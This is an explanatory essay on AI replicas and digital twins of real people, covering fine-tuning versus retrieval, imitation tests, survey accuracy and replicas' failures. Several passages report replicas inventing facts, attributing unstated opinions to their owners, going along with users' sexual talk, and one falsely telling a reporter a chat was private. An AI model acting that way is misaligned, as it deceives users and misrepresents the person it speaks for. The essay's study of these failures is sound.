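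This is good evidence that fine-tuning helps with style, but each prompted model saw only a single sample chat of 15 to 38 messages, while the fine-tuned model had trained on thousands of examples. When trained on only 500 examples, Llama did about as well as Claude. A prompt with 25,000 tokens of real messages, like the one Wellyanto and colleagues used, is much stronger than one with a single sample chat. The commercial models also date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at copying a style from samples.

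The memory system made less difference to the overall result. Fine-tuned Llama passed in 42% of chats without it and 44% with it, which is well within the margin of error. The memory system raised testers' ratings in chats about personal experiences from 3.5 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale, but ratings fell slightly in chats about general topics. Shi and colleagues noticed that the models sometimes forced remembered details into conversations where they didn't belong.

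Guo and colleagues made a cleaner comparison because they used the same 7-billion-parameter model for every method. They asked 30 everyday questions and 30 about opinions and preferences. For each question, seven of the volunteer's friends ranked six replies by how likely each was to be genuine. One reply was the volunteer's own, and the other five came from fine-tuning alone, retrieval alone, a memory system alone, fine-tuning with retrieval, and fine-tuning with the memory system.

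The combinations did best. The friends ranked fine-tuning with retrieval above retrieval alone in 69% of comparisons, and above fine-tuning alone in 61%. Fine-tuning alone beat retrieval alone in 61%. Fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, where the replies had to be short and casual in the right way, while retrieval and memory helped more with questions about opinions and preferences. Asked about films, the fine-tuned model named two genres and asked the question back, which sounded like the volunteer. The retrieval system mentioned *The Lord of the Rings*, which it had found in the messages, but sounded less like the volunteer. The friends still picked the real reply more often than any of the imitations.

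The study had only one volunteer and seven judges, so the exact percentages don't mean much. The small model may also have put retrieval at a disadvantage, because a larger one could probably pick up more of the volunteer's style from the retrieved messages. It is easier to believe that training is better for style and retrieval for specific details, since this fits what Shi and colleagues saw when they added memory to a fine-tuned model. It also fits how the methods work. A habit like dropping capital letters shows up in thousands of examples, so training reinforces it. Someone may have given their opinion of a particular film only once, which is too little to change many parameters, but a search can still find it.

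The right method depends on what the agent is for. People use a replica like Lennybot to learn what its owner thinks, and they may want to check the source, so its builder should start with retrieval and a short profile. Fine-tuning is more worthwhile for an agent that drafts texts to people who know its principal well and would notice a wrong tone.

### When the archive grows or the model changes

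New episodes are easy to add to an archive that the agent searches, but the software usually still retrieves the same number of chunks. If Maria records another 300 hours, 50 chunks will cover about 0.35% of her archive instead of 0.7%. Cosine similarity also doesn't account for dates, so the search won't favour an opinion from last week over one from 2019 unless the builder adds a preference for recent material.

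More history helps only up to a point. Guo and colleagues gave their best system the latest year of messages, then added earlier years one at a time, up to ten. Its replies became more similar to the volunteer's until it had about eight years of messages, then the improvement levelled off and slightly reversed. The team thinks older messages may have brought in outdated habits. They tested only one person and measured similarity by overlap in wording, so the eight-year limit may not apply to other people. Still, a podcaster with a twenty-year archive has reason to test whether the first decade helps.

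A profile has a limited length, so someone has to decide what to replace. *PersonaTwin* (Chen, Lalor and colleagues, 2025) built profiles of more than 8,500 people from a health survey, and gave priority to the more recent statement when two contradicted each other. If someone who had denied smoking later mentioned an occasional cigarette, the denial stayed in the profile but was labelled as possibly out of date.

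A fine-tuned model learns nothing from new episodes until the builder trains it again. Removing material is harder than adding it. To remove an old remark from a retrieval system, the builder has to delete it from the archive, the index and any summaries. If the model was fine-tuned on the remark, its parameters have already changed, and the reliable solution is to fine-tune the original model again without that example.

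An agent can become out of date as its owner changes, and the owner may not notice. Wellyanto and colleagues call this "identity drift" and suggest that a product could occasionally ask a friend to guess whether the person or the agent wrote a message. If the friend could tell too easily, the software would update the agent's data.

Replacing the base model causes different problems. A profile and an archive are text, so the builder can give them to any model, but the new one may respond to them differently. Wellyanto and colleagues told their model not to write in Gemini's distinctive style, an instruction that would be pointless with another company's model. Their personality scores mainly made a polite model less polite, so with a blunter model the same scores might make Wellyanto sound rude.

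The builder can usually keep the search index when changing the model that writes the replies, because the index depends on a separate embedding model. If the builder changes the embedding model, the software has to process the whole archive again, since vectors from different embedding models aren't comparable.

Fine-tuning doesn't transfer to another model at all. LoRA's extra numbers are corrections to one model's parameters, so the builder has to keep the training examples and repeat the process for each new model. When a provider retires a hosted model, customers generally lose their fine-tuned versions of it. The owner of a replica based on an open model such as Llama can keep a copy indefinitely, but it will fall further behind newer models.

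The Personal Imitation Game system can no longer run. Google has retired the model, and the team destroyed the messages and the index when the study ended, as it had promised for the sake of the other people in the conversations. A commercial replica is more likely to keep its name but switch to a different model. Before the switch, its owner should ask both versions the same set of questions and compare the answers.

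## Tests of how closely the agent matches the person

An agent can sound like someone without matching their opinions, and it can get their opinions right without making the choices they would make. Suppose a trade fair invites Maria, the imaginary small-shop podcaster, to give a talk. Her agent might write in short sentences like hers, correctly say that she finds most trade fairs a waste of time, and decline the invitation, even though Maria would have accepted because an old friend runs the fair.

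Owners who judge their own agents tend not to distinguish between these things. When Allaire says that his agent captures how he thinks, he could mean any of them. The difference matters most when an owner decides what the agent may do without asking, because an agent that wrongly accepts something can commit its owner to it, while a wrong tone is embarrassing. Researchers have tested voice and opinions much more than choices, and the results for choices are the worst.

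### Sounding like the person

Wellyanto and colleagues tested their imitation of Wellyanto with a version of Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game. An interrogator chats by text for up to ten minutes with two players, the target, who behaves naturally, and an impersonator. All three know each other, and the interrogator has to say which player is the target. The team set a topic for each round, such as stopping a runaway train, so that the interrogator couldn't identify the target by asking about personal details such as a birthday present.

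Ten groups of three friends first played the game with people only, swapping roles over three rounds with a $10 prize in each. The interrogators picked the real target in 17 of 30 rounds (57%), close to the 50% expected by chance (p = 0.58). Even those who guessed wrong were 72% confident on average. If friends have this much trouble recognising each other, a program can do well in the game without closely resembling the person.

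The team then recruited 20 of Wellyanto's friends, who had known him for two to 13 years, and didn't tell them that one of the players was a program. In the first round, the system took Wellyanto's place and competed with a friend imitating him. The interrogators chose the system in 7 of 10 games. In the last round, the system played against Wellyanto himself, and the interrogators chose him in 13 of 20 games.

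Neither result differs reliably from chance. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the interrogators were only guessing. Ten coin tosses have 1,024 equally likely outcomes, and 176 of them (17%) contain seven or more heads. Including the outcomes with seven or more tails doubles this to 34%, so p = 0.34. The same calculation for 13 out of 20 gives p = 0.26. To reach the usual threshold of 0.05, the system would have had to beat the friends in at least 9 of 10 games, or Wellyanto would have had to beat the system in at least 15 of 20.

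The study was too small to show that the system is as convincing as Wellyanto, because it could reliably detect only a large difference. If his friends could really pick him out 65% of the time, a study with 20 games would still fail to detect this about three times in four. The team would need around 90 games to have a good chance of detecting it. The 95% confidence interval for how often friends choose Wellyanto runs from 43%, which would make the system slightly more convincing than he is, to 82%, which would mean his friends can usually tell them apart.

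The result against the friends is even weaker evidence of a close likeness, because each of those games compared only two imitations of Wellyanto, and the friend's may have been poor. When Wellyanto himself played against the system, he had to keep up two chats at once, which may have made him seem less like himself.

The friends' comments afterwards are more useful than the scores. Several thought the system exaggerated Wellyanto's style, for example by using too many emojis. One noticed that it wrote "let's gooooo" early in the chat, although he usually saves it for the end. Another had called the player incompetent and became suspicious when it didn't respond, because Wellyanto would have pushed back. That is a more serious problem than the emojis for anyone who wants an agent to negotiate for them. When the team asked directly, 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected that a player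 might be an AI.

How convincing an imitation seems depends heavily on who judges it. Guo and colleagues showed their volunteer's real replies and the imitations to the seven friends described earlier, who had all known him for at least three years, and to five strangers, who had only a basic profile of his work, education and demographics. The friends picked the real replies most often, but the strangers preferred the imitation that had a memory system but no fine-tuning, ranking it above the real replies by a margin far too large to be chance.

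The same imitation was among the least convincing to the friends. When asked whether he preferred the opportunities of big cities or the slower pace of small ones, the volunteer chose big cities because you meet all kinds of people there. The imitation's answer leaned towards big cities but mentioned sometimes wanting the quiet of a small town. His friends ranked this balanced answer last among the imitations, though a stranger may find it perfectly human. Neither study tested people like a podcast's regular listeners, who fall somewhere between friends and strangers.

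The social-media part of *TwinVoice* comes closer to testing a public voice. Du and colleagues gave each model about 15 past posts by a user of a Chinese microblog and asked it to choose the user's reply to a new post from four options. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, was right 53.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It scored 84.4% on the Telegram messages and 90.2% on characters from novels. On a sample of 50 microblog questions, GPT-5 scored 60% and three human annotators averaged 64%. The gap is only two questions, and the annotators presumably didn't know the users, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether a model could fool a user's friends.

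The models were worse at writing replies than at recognising them. When they wrote replies to the microblog posts and GPT-5 judged them using the same wrong answers, the best score was 38.7%. This figure is more relevant to a replica, which has to write its answers. But 15 posts is a tiny archive, and a model with hundreds of hours of someone's speech might do much better.

### Predicting what a person would say in a survey

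Researchers usually test opinions with surveys, because they can compare the agent's answer to each question with the person's. The best-known test is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of 1,052 Americans about their lives and views. The team put each transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person. They then asked it 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and behaviour.

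The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart, because people don't always agree with themselves. The headline result is a relative accuracy of 85%, defined as:

relative accuracy = agent's accuracy ÷ the person's own test-retest accuracy

A typical participant gives the same answer both times to about 144 of the 177 questions (81%), and her agent matches her original answer on about 122 (69%). The agent's relative accuracy is therefore about 0.85 (122 ÷ 144), but it still gets about 55 questions wrong.

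Dividing the agent's accuracy by the person's own consistency is reasonable, since an agent shouldn't be expected to match her answers more often than she repeats them herself. But it can make a poor agent look good on questions that people answer inconsistently. If someone repeats only 60% of her answers and the agent matches 54%, its relative accuracy is 90%, even though it is wrong nearly half the time.

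Much of the 85% doesn't depend on the interview. Random guessing would get 27% of the answers right, for a relative accuracy of about 33%. Agents given only the participant's age, race, gender and political ideology reached 71%, so the two-hour interview added 14 points. Most of this gain came from what people said rather than how they said it. When the team replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries that removed the participants' wording, relative accuracy fell only to 83%. An owner who mainly wants an agent to report her opinions therefore has little need to preserve her verbal habits.

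The results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) look much worse. The team worked with a panel of Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences. They created a digital twin of each person by putting that person's answers into a model's input, then ran 19 new studies on the people and their twins. The studies were pre-registered, meaning the team published the plan in advance so they couldn't choose their measures after seeing the results. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

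Peng and colleagues scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer came to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answered 6 when its human answered 5 scored 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748. The same model scored 0.734 with no personal information and 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts, so giving it more than 500 of the person's answers added almost nothing by this measure. Random answers scored 0.629, so a score of 0.7 is not much better than guessing.

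The team also measured whether the twins' answers reflected differences between people. For each outcome, they calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of answers rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means there is no such pattern. The average was 0.20, compared with 0.145 for demographics alone. Squaring 0.20 shows that the twins' answers accounted for roughly 4% of the variation between people.

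### How both results can be true

An agent can score well on relative accuracy and still be bad at telling people apart. For example, an agent might answer every question as an average American would. Most people rate public libraries above parking fines, so across many questions its answers will resemble almost anyone's. But on the question about libraries alone, it predicts the same rating for everyone, so it can't identify who likes libraries more than others do.

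Peng and colleagues measured correlation across people, one question at a time. They point out that Park and colleagues instead calculated it across questions for each person, which usually produces higher numbers. The accuracy scores have a similar weakness, because an agent can often match a person by choosing popular answers. Agents built from the same panel's answers had scored a relative accuracy of 88% in an earlier test, so the same method of building agents has produced both impressive and disappointing figures.

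Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same pattern with newer models. They tested twins built from that panel on 17 decision-making tasks, and accuracy ranged from 68% to 72% depending on the model. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than a random baseline. For each person, correlations across questions were medium to large.

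The questions also differ in difficulty. The General Social Survey asks about attitudes that people have often held for years, and many of its questions relate to things they mentioned in the interview. Peng and colleagues mostly asked about new situations. They also trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 people's real answers for each outcome, and even with this advantage its average correlation stayed below 0.29. The source material therefore probably explains some of the twins' failure, since 500 answers about personality and economics may contain little about whether someone would share a particular article.

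*Synthetic Personalities* supports this explanation. The study used a long-running German household survey with more than 900 answers per person, and tested models of 500 people on 183 questions whose answers the models had not been given. It reports an accuracy of up to 78.8%, on the same scale as Peng and colleagues, and a correlation across people of up to 0.59, about three times the figure of 0.20. The test questions came from the same survey as the models' input, which covers things like jobs, families and household equipment. A model given someone's job and family situation can probably infer many of the other answers. The result suggests that an agent can distinguish people fairly well when its material covers the subject of the question.

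The relevance of a person's data seems to matter more than the amount. When Zhang and Ma tested how well twins predicted personality scores, twins given only the most relevant answers did nearly as well as those given the full set, while twins given only demographics did worse. Maria's agent may predict her opinion of a new till system quite well from her podcasts but have almost no basis for predicting her politics.

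For replicas of public figures, the correlation is the more important result. If Lennybot mostly gave the advice a typical product manager would give, it might agree with Rachitsky on most questions but miss the opinions that made people want to hear from him.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which their twins differed systematically from people. The most basic is insufficient individuation, where the twins stayed too close to the base model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average twin's answers were 0.252 away from its human's but only 0.175 away from those of the same model with no personal information. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

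When the twins did differ from the base model, they relied heavily on demographics, which Peng and colleagues call stereotyping. A twin built from all 500 answers was only 0.132 away from one built from the 14 demographic facts. If agents built from podcasts do the same, Maria's could fill the gaps in her archive with whatever the model associates with female shopkeepers of her age.

The twins were also more accurate for some people than others, a problem known as representation bias. They did better with people with more education and income, and with people with moderate political views and religious attendance. Many podcasters are educated and well off, which should help, but those whose unusual political views attract their audience may be harder to imitate.

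The twins showed an ideological bias in being more positive about people and technology than the participants were. They were more likely to say that most people can be trusted, more accepting of hiring by algorithm, and less bothered by targeted advertising. Someone known for criticising the technology industry should check their replica's answers on that subject especially carefully.

The last distortion is hyper-rationality. The twins showed knowledge that their humans lacked and made fewer of the usual errors of judgement. People tend to stick with a preselected option, and the twins reproduced this effect in a classic experiment but not in a new one, probably because the published result was in the model's training data.

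Park and colleagues responded to these criticisms in a 2026 revision of their study, using the same participants and a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Interviews alone gave a raw accuracy of 69.4%, barely higher than in the original. Adding the participants' answers to other survey questions raised it to about 73%, compared with about 80% for the participants' own consistency. If this comparison is a guide, most of the remaining improvement will have to come from something other than a better model.

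Combining interviews and surveys also reduced most of the distortions, but not hyper-rationality. The typical gap between agents and real people was about half as large for agents with interviews and surveys as for agents with only demographics. Agents with only demographics agreed with the generic model 75% of the time and with the person they represented 61% of the time. For agents with both interviews and surveys, the figures were 64% and 73%. These agents also agreed with the person slightly more often than with the demographic stereotype.

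These improvements appeared on the General Social Survey and in a few experiments, and it is unclear how far they would carry over to the new situations that Peng and colleagues used. Three of the researchers, including Park, have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but revised the paper afterwards. Outside researchers can apply for access to the survey answers but not the interviews, so the central result is difficult to check independently.

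### Choosing as the person would

The strongest evidence about choices comes from five economic games that participants in the same study played for real money. In the dictator game, for example, one player decides how much of a sum to share with another. The team converted every choice to a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far each agent's prediction was from the person's choice.

| Method of prediction | Average error |
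|---|---|
| The person's own choice, compared with two weeks later | 0.21 |
| Agent with demographics only | 0.27 |
| The average choice, predicted for everyone | 0.28 |
| Agent with the interview | 0.28 |
| Agent with the interview and surveys | 0.29 |
| Random guessing | 0.39 |

These figures come from the revised version of the paper by Park and colleagues. The differences between the agents could be due to chance, and none of the agents did meaningfully better than predicting the average choice for everyone. The interviews helped agents predict people's opinions but not what they did with money. On a second measure, the correlation between predicted and actual choices, agents given more than demographics scored somewhat lower than those given only demographics.

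Fine-tuning a model on the participants' answers reduced the error to 0.24, but the model did this by giving nearly everyone the same answer. It had only found a better guess for the group, so an owner who saw just the error would wrongly think that the agent had learned something about her.

Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. This is also a concern for agents built from podcasts, which are full of expressed values but contain little about the host's private decisions. However, small games between strangers are very different from the decisions an agent would make for its principal, and a record of her past fees might predict the next one quite well.

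Zhang and Ma found a similar gap in tests of decision-making biases. The models reproduced between 5 and 11 of the 16 effects that appeared in the human participants. In a scenario about vaccination, about 45% of people typically refuse, because they would feel worse about harm caused by acting than by failing to act. Five of the models refused between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time. In another task, people's estimates of the number of African countries shift towards a number that the researcher has just mentioned. Three of the models mostly gave the correct answer, 54, regardless of that number.

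If Maria keeps buying from a failing supplier out of loyalty, an agent that avoids her mistakes might help her by pointing out the cost. But if it switches suppliers on her behalf, it is making its own decision and presenting it as hers. Peng and colleagues suggest thinking of these agents as well-informed advisers instead of copies, which fits the evidence better.

Zhang and Ma also tested whether the models took account of time. They used data from people who had answered questions at several points in the COVID-19 pandemic, and gave the models the date and information about events at the time. This usually made little difference to accuracy, even though the models could generally identify the date and events they had been given. If an agent is built from an archive that covers many years, dating each passage may not be enough to make it answer as the person would today, although the study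 didn't test such an archive.

### Testing a public figure on new decisions

The people in these tests were mostly private individuals, survey panel members and anonymous social-media users. Most of the agents answered questions or chatted, and only the games involved choices with money at stake. No test compared an agent of a public figure with a large public archive against that person's new decisions.

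An agent of a public figure might do better or worse. A long-running podcast contains far more speech than a two-hour interview, and the base model may already have learned about the host from public sources. But the archive contains only what she chose to say in public, and the studies suggest that adding more of the wrong material helps little.

Public figures are also harder to test fairly. If a builder asks Maria's agent a question from an old interview, her answer may already be in the model's training data, even if the builder removed that interview from the archive. A correct reply would then show only that the model had memorised her answer. The builder can avoid this by testing the agent on decisions that Maria hasn't made, or at least hasn't discussed publicly.

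To test the agent, Maria could record her own decisions about real invitations, fees and guests before seeing what it would choose. A few weeks later, she could decide some of these cases again without looking at her first answers, to measure how consistent she is. The builder should then compare the agent with the same model given only her name and a short biography, to show how much the archive contributes.

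The builder also needs to compare the agent with a very simple rule, such as refusing everything. Suppose Maria gets 100 invitations and accepts 10. An agent that refuses them all agrees with her 90% of the time but loses every engagement she wanted. Another agent might accept 8 of those 10 and wrongly accept 12 of the others. It agrees with her only 86% of the time, but it could be much more useful if it drafts replies for her to check. If it sends the replies itself, its wrong acceptances could cause much more trouble. Maria should count wrong acceptances and wrong refusals separately, and decide how bad each would be for her.

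## What the agent says when the archive has no answer

When someone asks a question that the archive doesn't cover, an agent often answers anyway, in the same voice and with the same confidence as when it has a source. Suppose Maria, the imaginary small-shop podcaster, has never said what she paid for her first delivery van. If a listener asks her replica, the search still returns the passages closest to the question, perhaps about deliveries or the cost of fitting out a shop. The model then writes a likely reply, which in this case includes a price, even though the passages don't contain one for the van. The invented price sounds like Maria because the model imitates her short sentences from the passages.

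Part of an invented answer can come from the question. If a listener asks how Maria coped when the rent forced her to close her second shop, the question already includes the closure and its cause. Unless a passage contradicts these details, the model may well describe how she coped.

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied the general problem in *Sufficient Context*, using ordinary question-answering systems instead of replicas. They call retrieved text sufficient if it contains enough information to support a plausible answer. A passage can be on the right subject and still be insufficient. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. When the text was insufficient, the models tended to give a wrong answer more often than they declined to answer. The best ones were still right 35% to 62% of the time, probably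 partly because of what they had learned in training. A replica can use the same general knowledge to explain how sales tax works, but not to give the price of Maria's van.

Newer models often answer a question even when they can identify it as outside a character's knowledge. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested six models playing 40 real and fictional characters. One run asked whether the character knew of something, such as an invention from after the character's lifetime. A separate run asked a factual multiple-choice question about the same thing, with "I cannot answer that question" or similar as the correct option. GPT-5.5 correctly denied the knowledge 86.9% of the time but declined the factual question only 45.2% of the time. The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, declined it 64.4% of the time. These characters were already in the models' training data, unlike a replica built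 from an archive, and a multiple-choice test differs from ordinary conversation. Still, the result suggests that telling a model to stay within what Maria has said won't be enough.

### Invented facts

The journalist Evan Ratliff connected a clone of his voice to ChatGPT and a phone line for the first season of his podcast *Shell Game*. He recounts in Radiolab's *Shell Game* (2024) that he told it to have a customer service problem suited to whichever company it was calling, so he had asked for some of the invention. It complained to one company about slow internet. When an employee of the card company Discover asked whether he had a debit or credit card with them, it said he had a credit card. On another call it gave its account number as 123456789, then changed it to 987654321 when the employee couldn't find that account.

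The clone had almost no information about Ratliff at that stage, but giving it more didn't solve the problem. Ratliff wrote a long biography for the clone and sent the clone to a therapist, who asked about any earlier diagnosis. The clone reported mild depression and anxiety, then added that a professional had mentioned a tendency towards perfectionism, a word that wasn't in the biography. Ratliff thought the description had some truth in it and could see how the model might have deduced it from what he had written about work, but no therapist had ever told him so.

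The therapist asked where the perfectionism came from, and the clone described the pressure to excel it had felt growing up. Each reply becomes part of the input for the next, so the model treats what it invented as established fact. Ratliff thought the therapist's skill made this worse, because her questions pushed the clone towards deeper problems than the biography contained. A good interviewer could push a podcaster's replica beyond its source material in the same way.

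The model also does not reliably detect when a conversation makes no sense. In Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), Ratliff recalls having two copies of his clone phone each other. Each asked about the other's children and named its own, but neither remarked that the names were the same. If the software saves conversations to the agent's memory, a later search can retrieve an invented fact as though it came from the archive.

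### Opinions the person never stated

Mark Sewards, a Labour member of the British parliament, launched an AI replica of himself in August 2025 with Neural Voice, a start-up in his constituency. It combined GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with his speeches, his positions and his usual answers to constituents' problems. In PoliticsHome's *I Spoke To Britain's First AI MP*, a reporter asked it about earlier Labour governments. It said that Tony Blair's decision to enter the Iraq war had divided the party and damaged public trust, although Sewards himself had never spoken publicly about Iraq.

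Sewards told the reporter that the replica was drawing on his policy positions and other responses he had given it. He may be right, but almost any summary of the period would contain the same remark. Like the survey twins that stayed close to the base model, the replica could easily have filled a gap with a generic opinion. Such an opinion is hard to detect because it doesn't seem out of character for a Labour politician.

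The same replica agreed to write a profile for the dating app Tinder, although Sewards is married with children. This got more attention than the answer about Iraq but probably did less harm, since few readers would conclude that he was looking for a date, while a voter could easily believe the answer about Iraq.

### Old views given as current

An opinion the person has since abandoned can be harder to catch than an invented one if nobody has marked it as abandoned, because it has a genuine source in the archive. Its retrieval score will be high, so a rule that makes the replica refuse when it finds nothing relevant won't block it.

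Sewards's replica had a milder version of this problem. The Washington Post (2025) asked it about Palestinian statehood and got a careful answer in favour of a two-state solution. The prime minister had recently announced that Britain would recognise a Palestinian state that September unless Israel met certain conditions. The replica had no answer when the reporter asked about the timeline, which was unhelpful but better than confidently describing the previous policy.

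### Agreement with the user

CarynAI, a replica of the Snapchat influencer Caryn Marjorie, is the best-known early example of users drawing a replica into saying things the person would not have said. *The $1-a-minute ‘virtual girlfriend’ bot has seen a surge in users* (Sternlicht, 2023) reports that Marjorie and developers at Forever Voices built it by combining 2,000 hours of her YouTube content with GPT-4. It brought in $71,610 from 1,000 users in its first week of testing. Marjorie and the developers said that its inclination towards sexual language had surprised them. Sternlicht was doubtful, since they were selling it as a virtual girlfriend.

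According to The Conversation, users became sexually aggressive and the bot played along. The bot also started sexual conversations itself, so the users' behaviour can't be the whole explanation. The cause might have been the instructions, the base model or the way the bot remembered earlier chats. Ratliff warns that in AI experiments generally, small changes in a prompt can alter an agent's behaviour a great deal, so an outsider who hasn't seen the prompt doesn't really know what happened.

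404 Media's *Users Can't Speak to Viral AI Girlfriend CarynAI* reported that the first version stopped working on 23 October 2023, around the time police arrested the chief executive of Forever Voices for allegedly trying to set fire to his apartment. Marjorie then sold the rights to another company, BanterAI, whose version was meant to be friendly instead of romantic. Users still shared their fantasies with it, and she said that its replies disturbed her more than the users' messages did. She ended it in early 2024, feeling that she had lost control of it.

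Replicas don't always agree with the people they talk to. Sewards says someone spent long conversations trying to get his replica to endorse various repressive governments, and it never did. A business replica is more likely to go wrong on ordinary questions. If a listener has already signed a lease and asks Maria's replica whether it was a good idea, the easiest reply is to congratulate them.

### Refusing to answer

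The simplest remedy is to make the software refuse to answer when no passage scores above a threshold. Some suppliers of customer-service bots and course tutors offer this as a setting. OneTutor, which answers students' questions from a teacher's materials, warns that its strict mode will more often report that it can't find an answer, while its flexible mode may add information the teacher never supplied.

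Suppose listeners ask Maria's replica 100 questions, and her archive contains the answers to 70 of them. With a low threshold, the replica answers 66 of those 70 and 24 of the other 30, so only 73% of its answers have support in the archive. With a high threshold, it answers 48 of the 70 and 4 of the other 30. That raises the share of supported answers to 92%, but the replica also refuses 18 more questions that Maria had answered on air.

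A similarity threshold also doesn't test whether a passage contains the answer. A passage about vans can closely match a question about the price of a van without giving the price. Joren and colleagues had a model judge whether the retrieved text was sufficient to answer the question, and the best version agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. They then combined this kind of judgement with the answering model's own confidence to decide whether the system should answer or abstain. Among the questions it answered, the share of correct answers rose by between 2% and 10%. Training a model to abstain worked less well. One model they fine-tuned refused more often but also gave fewer correct answers.

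The builder can also put the rule in the standing instructions. The research prototype in *AI YOU Town* (2026) instructs its model not to claim experiences beyond the material it has received. This takes little effort, but the results from Han and colleagues are a reason not to rely on it. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) adds that small changes in formatting can affect whether a model keeps to what its character knows. An owner who edits the instructions should therefore test the refusals again, even if the edit seems trivial.

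### Citing the episode

A link to the episode lets a listener check the answer. AskVault, which sells chatbots for businesses, attaches three to five source passages to every reply and has the bot name its source aloud on phone calls. A reply can still cite a passage that doesn't support its claim, as another supplier's help page, *My answer looks wrong*, warns. AskVault's documentation therefore goes too far in claiming that these measures prevent the bot from quietly inventing facts. A link also helps only if someone follows it, and most people who ask a replica a question are trying to avoid listening to the episode.

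Delphi (2024) advised its customers to tell people that a clone is "not making things up" and gives citations when necessary. The following year, the replica of Delphi's chief executive falsely told a reporter that their chat was private.

### Labelling an inference

Suppose a shopkeeper asks Maria's replica, "Should I open on Sundays?" Maria may never have discussed Sunday opening, but she may have said a lot about staff costs and trying things out cheaply. A refusal would leave that material unused, so the right reply depends on what the search finds.

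If Maria has covered the subject, the replica can answer from the archive: "I tried it for a year and stopped, because the takings barely covered the wages. I talked about it in the March 2024 episode."

If Maria has only discussed related topics, the agent can offer a labelled inference: "Maria hasn't talked about Sunday opening. She usually tells people to test a change for a month before committing, so this program's guess is that she'd suggest trying four Sundays and counting the takings."

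If the agent finds nothing useful in the archive, it can refuse to answer and say, "Maria hasn't talked about this, so I can't tell you what she thinks. You can leave the question for her."

The inference uses Maria's name instead of the first person because "I'd probably try it for a month" sounds like Maria being unsure, and the listener can't tell that a program is guessing. Using her name makes this clear, but it interrupts the impression of talking to her, which many customers are paying for. The model also has to identify correctly which of its sentences are inferences. If Ratliff's clone had used such labels, it might have offered perfectionism as a guess, or it might still have reported the diagnosis without one.

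### Barred subjects and reading transcripts

Owners can bar an agent from discussing whole subjects. Sewards's replica wouldn't discuss Donald Trump or the British prime minister, and it refused to give Sewards's views on AI when a writer for PC Gamer asked for them. That refusal was strange, because Sewards had launched the replica to show what AI could do. A list of barred subjects also covers only what somebody thought of in advance, and a politician might not think to include Tinder.

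In *What ‘AI Mark’ taught me about the realities of the new technology*, Sewards reports that useful conversations needed looser limits, but loosening them even slightly brought back the risk of dating profiles. After thousands of conversations, he tightened the limits until the replica responded only to key phrases, which made it hard to tell apart from an ordinary chatbot.

He also read every transcript, and concluded that the replica had saved him no time. At three minutes per conversation, an owner with Lennybot's traffic of about 100 conversations a day would need five hours a day. Reading only the conversations in which the search found weak matches would be quicker, but would miss out-of-date opinions. Either way, the user has already received the answer by the time the owner reviews it. Reviewing transcripts is more useful for finding gaps in the archive, as AI Anno's team did with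 its unanswered questions.

### Why a person's name makes the error worse

When Maria's replica recommends opening on Sundays, it makes a claim about shops, as a general chatbot would, but the listener also takes the advice as Maria's opinion. The advice can be sound even if Maria doesn't believe it. The listener can check the advice against other sources, but often only Maria can correct a false claim about what she believes, and she may not know that anyone has heard it.

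Users may also blame the person whose name is on bad advice. In March 2026 the journalist Julia Angwin sued the owner of Grammarly over Expert Review, a feature that gave writing feedback under the names of real writers and editors who, she alleges, had not agreed to it. According to *Grammarly Lawsuit Alleges Software Uses Names of Journalists, Authors*, she argues in her complaint that a user who got a bad grade after following the advice could blame her. She has also said that the edits made sentences worse. A disclaimer stated that the experts had no affiliation with the product, but their names were still on the advice. The company announced on 11 March that it would disable the feature.

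False quotations can spread well beyond their first audience. In 2025 a news story quoted Bill de Blasio, the former mayor of New York, criticising Zohran Mamdani's tax plans, but the words came from someone else, who had written them with ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). Other outlets repeated the quotation and it spread on social media before de Blasio denied saying it. He said afterwards that all anyone can do about a false quotation is go online and deny it.

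De Blasio could at least say that he had nothing to do with the quotation. An owner who has launched a replica, supplied its material and told people that it speaks for her will find it harder to disown an answer, whatever the law says about her liability. She has to convince people that the answer was wrong without leading them to ignore all the others.

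## The goals an agent is given and how it pursues them

An archive records what someone said but doesn't give an agent a goal, so anyone who wants to know her aims has to guess them from what she said. Maria, the imaginary podcaster, may have made a hundred episodes about hiring because she wants small shops to survive, or because the subject attracts good guests. Even when she states an aim outright, an agent could respond in several ways. If she says on air that every high street needs a hardware shop, the agent could write to councils, advertise her course to ironmongers, or do nothing.

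A program's goal here is a result that its instructions and training make it work towards. The owner writes some goals into the standing instructions. The base model's developers add another by training it to be helpful to whoever is writing to it. Ratliff, the journalist who cloned his own voice, told Clearer Thinking that companies make models flattering and humanlike partly for commercial reasons and could have trained them differently. The agent's supplier also has commercial interests, which can influence any instructions it adds. Whoever is talking to the agent gives it further goals by asking it for things.

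### A fan asks about the course

Suppose Maria sells a $300 course on opening a shop, and fans pay $20 a month to talk to her replica. One fan writes that he is excited about the course, has $400 in savings and will open a market stall in three weeks. Should he buy it?

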